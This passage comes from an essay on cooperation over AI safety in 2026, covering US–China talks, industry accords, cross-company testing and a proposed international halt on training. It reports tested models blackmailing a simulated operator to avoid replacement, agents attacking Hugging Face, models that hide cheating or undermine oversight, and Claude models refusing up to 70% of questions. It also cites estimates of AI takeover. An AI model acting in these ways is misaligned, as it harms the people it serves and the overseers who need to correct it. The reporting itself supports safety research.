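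After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

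The announcement left out the most important details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that senior officials mostly contacted one another directly. Bucknall and colleagues include a shared definition of an AI incident among the protocols they consider suitable for rivals, so developing one would be a good first task for joint research and would require fairly few resources.

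Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced AI. Accounts differ on what the meeting produced.

| Date | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet; both governments announced the channel |
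| Before 19 November | Plan to share warnings and testing methods | Bessent's statement |
| 19 November | More cooperation on AI | Chinese written account |
| 20 November | People always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's statement |
| 20 November | The two countries could work together on safeguards | Trump's remarks to reporters |

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, by China's account, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had used similar words about human control in Washington.

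Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 nuclear commitment because it also covers other weapons. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is "involved". On the day of the meeting, the Chinese, Russian and American leaders did publish a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, so they were able to put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to.

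The plan to share testing methods is the closest of these steps to joint research. It would be collaboration if officials ran a test together, but only coordination if they just exchanged descriptions of their tests. Reports of the September and November meetings describe no joint experiment, research fund or laboratory. Some joint work may have begun without publicity, but the talks are not evidence of it.

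It seems premature to dismiss all this as empty diplomacy, because the Soviet and American governments needed 14 years to get from the test treaty to their joint experiment, and their scientists could not have visited each other's sites without political permission. But many AI forecasts leave less time than that. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes bold joint action "very difficult". Trump's remarks after Shenzhen fit this description. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he proposes joint safeguards and also says that "whoever wins SI wins".

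### Chips, models and a declaration

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also made cooperation harder. On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries promised to protect the supply chain for AI and to act together against theft and smuggling. Their definition of sensitive technology includes knowledge as well as goods and software, so a strict reading could make their scientists more cautious about working with Chinese colleagues. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed closed and exclusive groups.

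A day later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. American rules already barred China from buying the best ones, and the most advanced it could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. The new rules also restrict remote access, which had allowed Chinese organisations to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. China threatened to retaliate. The shared cluster that Bucknall and colleagues describe would conflict with these rules if it used the latest American chips, because most of its Chinese users would access it remotely.

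The two countries are also closing off their models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an American system in which officials use export controls to decide who may use the strongest models. China was moving towards similar controls and had told users to remove models made by Anthropic. Researchers who may not use each other's models cannot easily repeat each other's safety tests. If an American team found a failure in a private model, a Chinese team could not examine the model to confirm it.

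In the race model, the chip controls could improve safety, because a longer lead lets the leader be more careful when everyone knows who is ahead. But the controls may also increase hostility. If they extended the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised hostility (e) from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. These figures are invented, and a small enough rise in hostility would increase safety instead. The argument also assumes that the United States would use its lead to improve safety, but Bessent described the lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models and did not mention slowing down.

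Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of trade restrictions to obtain a deal that binds both sides. The United States could then offer to relax its trade restrictions in return for concessions, which would give China a reason to cooperate that unconditional restrictions do not.

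Joint research can begin before that bargain is reached. Engineers could use older chips, including the H200s that China is already allowed to buy, to develop and test many ways of measuring compute, and publish the software for anyone to inspect. They would still need visas, money and permission from both governments, but neither country would have to hand over its best chips or its latest model.

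## Safety research shared among competing companies

Governments can arrange research on older chips, but private companies own the newest models and most of the compute needed to study them, and employ many of the field's researchers. The companies also decide whether to use a method once somebody finds it, so A in the formula for risk depends mainly on them. However, a company may lose customers if it helps a rival or delays a product for safety.

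### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because an AI company's compute grows quickly. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the compute over the four years, so it could have provided most of the compute at the end. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

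In December 2023 the team published a useful experiment in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. On language tasks, the trained model performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability. Anthropic's automated researchers later worked on the same problem.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He then joined Anthropic.

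Nobody outside OpenAI could check the pledge or enforce it. Researchers who depend on company compute should ask for a share of current capacity, measured in chip-hours and reported every quarter to someone who doesn't work for the company.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research, agree on good practice and share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and several charitable donors also started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. OpenAI alone later gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, which is about three quarters of the size of that fund.

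In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This suits competitors, because a company that warns its rivals about a new way around its safeguards reveals little that would help them build a better model. The exchanges are mostly private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much members share.

### Two rivals test each other's models

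In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They used an API, which lets software send questions to a model and receive answers, and each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers. Both published their results in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for sycophancy, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and ability to undermine oversight. It placed the models in simulated conversations and office tasks, some of which gave them a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model tested, including Anthropic's, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being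 replaced.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but jailbreaks worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

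Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so the results are not a fair ranking. The exercise was more useful for finding problems that a developer's own tests might miss. But neither company gave the other its model weights or let it examine the models' internal workings. The models were also already on sale, so any faults found could help improve later models but came too late to prevent the release of these.

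The companies remained commercial rivals. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service.

### The agreement that failed

A year later, the two companies nearly made mutual testing a legal obligation. The Information first reported this in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the proposed terms would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models and required it to keep none of the test data.

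Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as still under way. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The Information's past-tense headline fits the podcast's account better.

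Ehsan suggests three reasons for the failure but offers no evidence that any of them was decisive. Two are that testing shows a rival a model's weaknesses and that it gives the rival answers it could use for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Both seem weak here, because the deal covered models that any customer could already question and barred the companies from keeping the data.

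Liability is a more convincing explanation. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a fault and OpenAI released the model anyway, an injured customer's lawyers could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar at a conference, said the liability "would be enormous". A company can reduce this legal risk by never asking a rival to examine its models, even though safety requires such checks. Ehsan argues that a rule for every developer would remove the disadvantage of volunteering first. He also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other's models and keep smaller competitors out without making anything safer.

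### Pressure from employees and Amodei's three steps

In 2026, some of the pressure on the companies came from their own staff. Employees wrote an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and The Information reported that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies partly in response to employees' fears. Employees cannot commit their employer to anything, but companies competing for scarce researchers have a reason to listen to them.

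Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to use the competition for recruits to spread safety practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

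On 12 September 2026 Amodei took up the letter's theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

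He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
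3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's argument but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not prevent accidents with models still inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

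A developer might unknowingly train a model to hide cheating. Embedded evaluators with access to the training records would have a better chance of noticing this than outsiders with an API, who can see only how the finished model behaves. Evaluators could also check a promise such as OpenAI's 20% compute pledge by looking at who had used the chips.

However, the evaluators Amodei describes would only check and report, so they would depend on others to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, but it can order a plant to shut down. Evaluators may also hesitate to publish something that would lead the company to withdraw its invitation. The pledge would be stronger if each company stated publicly who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and what they may disclose without permission.

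The third step conflicts with another part of Amodei's plan. He wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, but China would have little reason to accept a pace that kept it behind.

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. He presents the principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz disputes the belief behind both essays that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to do the same.

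### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each one promises to:

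- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The companies also agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. This is the accord's only provision for joint work, and it could cover research on how to test for misalignment. Under the rest of the accord, each company pursues a common goal separately, which Bucknall and colleagues call coordination.

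The agreement is voluntary. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to. The accord originally had no timetable. The companies agreed to several dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

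| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a process for monitoring alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place and, if it meets its aim, held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord more useful, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is less clear what the auditor will be able to conclude. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but accounting has detailed rules, and a regulator inspects the large audit firms. Alignment has no comparable rules, so although an auditor can confirm that a monitor is switched on and that someone reads its alerts, nobody yet knows how to certify that a model that behaves well in tests is aligned.

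The government's own follow-up is a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February.

### The Paris call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is open to new signatories. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the initial signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI;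 and four non-profit organisations, including LawZero. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan among the countries that endorsed it.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of the promises. Developers would tell the public what their most advanced models can do and what risks they know of, have a way to interrupt a model's operation, and let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. Governments would clarify who pays for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

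Signatories would also develop a common framework for evaluating models, building on the work of the international network of safety institutes. The evaluations would cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in one public collection. This collection would be the most useful part for researchers, who could compare failures across companies without negotiating access with each one. Companies would also have to publish their test settings, because differences in set-up distorted the scores in the network's joint tests.

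The call is not binding, and the French presidency's statement contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Britain took part in the meeting and wants to pursue the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027, but it is not among the initial signatories. The American Treasury secretary also attended. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron said he had obtained commitments "from everyone", which is hard to reconcile with those missing signatures.

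Membership of the various arrangements overlaps less than one might expect.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum, by 2024 | White House accord | Paris call, initial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
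| Mistral | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all three, and no Chinese developer belongs to any. If only these two companies adopted a method, A could still be low.

### What competition law allows

American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as a serious offence, much like fixing prices, because customers usually pay more as a result. Courts are more lenient towards joint research and weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 confirms this approach and limits the damages that research partners can face if they notify the government. Two companies can therefore probably work together on a test for deception by AI models, but an agreement not to train larger models for six months would be much riskier.

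This distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no exemption from competition law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing development. Anthropic's Amodei, who does want to slow development, asked the government to consider an exemption. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the leading developers could count as restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

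Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would make it safer for companies to warn each other, but because it covers only information sharing, it would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down.

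Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of joint research between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. It argued that because the companies shared everything, none would gain by developing a control first. The carmakers settled the case. A joint programme on AI safety could delay safeguards in the same way if members agreed that nobody would adopt an expensive one before the others.

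Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, argues that the leading companies could use demands for stricter safety to preserve their lead and write the rules for everyone else, though Cohere did sign the Paris call. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had suggested one funded by industry, overseen by the government and staffed by independent experts. That arrangement would answer part of Gomez's objection, provided the leading companies did not choose the experts. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

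### Secrets and investors

Safety research often requires the information that companies guard most closely. A researcher who wants to know why a model cheats needs to see what its developer rewarded during training, but the rewards may also explain why the model is good at programming. Embedding evaluators in a company would let more people leak such details or the model's weights. The company can reduce this risk by checking evaluators' backgrounds and keeping their work on its own computers, but these measures also make it easier for the company to control what evaluators see.

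Investors expect AI companies to grow. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed confidentially for a possible stock market flotation and that xAI raised $20 billion to expand faster. Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, doubts that the industry should set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit Anthropic better than a company trying to catch up, though this doesn't make Amodei insincere.

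Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. It protects directors who choose caution, but members of the public cannot sue them for choosing profit. Going public could help in one way, because a listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that breaks a public promise can therefore sometimes face legal consequences, but it can avoid most of this risk by making vague promises or announcing that its policy has changed.

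### Whether a shared danger is enough

People who expect voluntary cooperation to work can point to the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, electricity companies realised that another accident at any plant could close every plant. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect each member's plants and share what they learn. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, credited it with large improvements in safety. The attack on Hugging Face could have a similar effect on AI companies, because a worse incident might lead governments to restrict all of them. Standards talks, evaluator pledges and two collective agreements within about four months suggest that the companies recognise this risk.

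The nuclear institute had two advantages, however. Most electricity companies served separate regions, so they could share their methods without losing customers. A regulator also backed the institute. When one company ignored the institute's repeated warnings about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987.

The chemical industry tried similar cooperation on safety, without penalties. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canada's chemical industry association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that its American counterpart adopted in 1988. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the American members with other chemical companies and found no sign that members reduced their pollution faster, and some evidence that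 they reduced it more slowly. Some companies may have joined to improve their reputation without intending to do the work.

A safety promise without penalties will hold if the companies are likely enough to keep competing. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year while both keep a costly safety promise. If one secretly breaks the promise, that company earns $14 billion that year. The other then gives up the promise too, and each earns $8 billion a year after that because accidents drive customers away. Let p be the chance each year that the competition continues for another year. In billions of dollars, keeping the promise is worth 10/(1 − p) in total and breaking it is worth 14 + 8p/(1 − p), so a company does better by keeping it only if p is more than two thirds.

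If breaking the promise would bring $26 billion in the first year, p must be at least 89%. A fine of $3 billion would lower the requirement from 67% to 33% in the first case, but only from 89% to 87% in the second. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how ordinary fines could support a promise about ordinary products. The promise would probably be most likely to fail when the danger is greatest, because a company that believes it is about to build superintelligence would expect a much larger prize and might not expect the competition to last another year.

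OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the promised compute when it wanted the chips for other work, and Anthropic changed its safety policy to allow weaker safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. A year later, MIT Technology Review found progress on testing and cybersecurity, which companies need anyway, and more work to do on public reporting of what their systems could do, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that the Paris call asks for the right things but will not work without regulators to follow it up.

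The sceptics have the better evidence about promises to slow down, because companies give up the most by keeping them. Companies give up much less by sharing warnings, repeating each other's tests and publishing methods, and the 2025 exercise shows that rivals will do some of this without a law. But the failed agreement of 2026 suggests that fear of liability can stop even this kind of cooperation. Lawmakers could help by protecting companies that seek outside tests and act on the results, while keeping them liable if they ignore the results.

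Two proposed US laws would make some of the checks compulsory. InfoCom reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and that senators are drafting a bill to let the commerce secretary have models tested before release. OpenAI reportedly supports both. The laws would remove the disadvantage that American developers face relative to each other if they volunteer first, but binding developers elsewhere would require an international agreement.

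## An international halt that gives research more time

As well as spreading safety rules, an international agreement could impose a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI everywhere until alignment research has caught up. The argument for a halt is that even a very large research effort fails if superintelligence arrives first.

If superintelligence is five years away, the 20-year research task in the earlier example needs a delay of 4.2 years even with ten times the research effort.

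| Size of the field, relative to today | Years to a solution | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 years |
| 2 | 14 | 9 years |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.2 years |
| 100 | 8.1 | 3.1 years |

More research shortens the delay the world needs, but in this example the delay cannot fall below three years, because the sequential steps alone take eight years. Under the earlier assumptions, automated researchers could cut the delay to about four months, provided nobody also used them to build superintelligence sooner.

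One country cannot easily delay superintelligence by several years on its own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a halt that covers every country.

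### The draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. Their full text, published in November 2025, has 15 articles and a commentary, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

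The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the system from day to day, and either government could veto its decisions.

The agreement would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations | Rule |
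|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned, with the same exception |

These limits are strict enough that the ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. By comparison, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government only above 10^26. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. Counting operations avoids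 this problem, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips. Under the draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared by its government within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so cheating with a small undeclared cluster would be slow. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing services. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

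Inspectors in the data centres could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

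A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, whether or not the country had joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The halt would last until development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. The authors suggest several conditions for lifting it: a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

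### Which safety research could continue

Researchers could keep testing existing models and studying how they work inside, as long as this did not make AI much more capable. They could also run small training experiments without permission. Each half-hour training run in Anthropic's August study, for example, used thousands of times fewer operations than the 10^22 at which monitoring starts.

New training methods would be harder to classify. The draft restricts any improvement that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI, even if its inventors only wanted to make AI safer. Such a rule might well have restricted reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example. A research division of the technical body would decide whether such work was "prohibited" or "controlled". Controlled work could continue under monitoring. Researchers also could not try a new alignment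 method in a run of more than 10^22 operations until it was added to the list of approved techniques, and either the United States or China could veto the addition.

The director-general could let safety evaluations exceed the upper limit, again subject to either government's veto. This exception may be very important. In one version of the earlier example, researchers spend four of the eight sequential years waiting for training runs and new models. If those steps require models that the halt forbids, researchers could not complete them however long the halt lasted. They would finish everything else and then be stuck, unless the coalition built slightly stronger models under guard and let them study the results.

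Scher and colleagues can reply that existing models have plenty of unexplained faults to study. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would give many researchers work to do. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, adds that people could keep using and studying today's models during a slowdown. But a fix for those models may fail on stronger ones, and a halt would delay finding out whether it does.

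In 2025, the draft focused on training because it assumed that existing models could not obviously do much to create superintelligence just by running. But by late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of its developers' research, so a halt would now also have to cover what finished models work on. The draft warned that this would require more invasive controls. An inspector would have to judge whether an automated researcher was improving a model's honesty or its abilities, and it might be doing both.

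### The Statement on Superintelligence and Christiano's slowdown

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is much shorter than the draft agreement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on this issue, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

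The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the statement is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording allows that interpretation. The statement sets no limit on computing and names nobody to enforce the prohibition, which probably helped such different people to sign it. Its second condition means that a technical solution would not be enough, because the public could fully understand the solution and still not want superintelligence.

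Christiano wants development to slow down now, for a more practical reason. In his November 2026 interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. He thinks developers would need to slow down at some point during such rapid progress, but worries that they would then be unable to. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks if a company held back a very powerful model for safety, someone might well steal the model or the methods behind it, leaving the company in a close race with a less careful rival. He would therefore slow down before such a model exists and use the time to improve security, governance and the detection of danger.

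In his first lecture, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry a roughly even chance of an AI takeover. He does not expect progress to slow by itself soon enough to help. BetaKit quotes him as saying there is "really no evidence" that it will slow in the next four years.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Statement on Superintelligence | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
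| What would stop | Large training runs and research that makes AI more capable | Development of superintelligence | Nothing completely at first; frontier development would slow |
| Until when | Alignment methods have a record of success, among other conditions | Scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Developers and governments are able to stop when necessary |
| Who would act | A coalition under the United States and China | Not stated | Companies and governments, through shared standards and international coordination |

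Christiano's slowdown might last less than 4.2 years, which in the example is too short for alignment research to succeed. It could still help, because secure laboratories and better warning systems would make a longer halt easier to impose.

### The Baruch Plan and the atomic agency

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946. It was based on an earlier report that had concluded that inspection alone would not work, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The plan therefore called for an international authority to own or manage the mines and the dangerous plants. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

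The United States would give up its bombs only when these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. The first dispute was about who would be vulnerable while the controls took effect, and the second was about who could punish a great power, so better inspectors could not have settled either. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

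The MIRI draft tries to avoid both disputes. The American and Chinese governments would stop at the same time, and each would keep a veto. But surprise inspections of suspected sites also require consensus on the council, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, its council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to discover what the inspectors might not be allowed to see.

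The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a narrower role than the authority Baruch proposed. Governments keep their reactors and uranium, and the agency checks that they do not divert material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. It can account for nuclear material by weight, and treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

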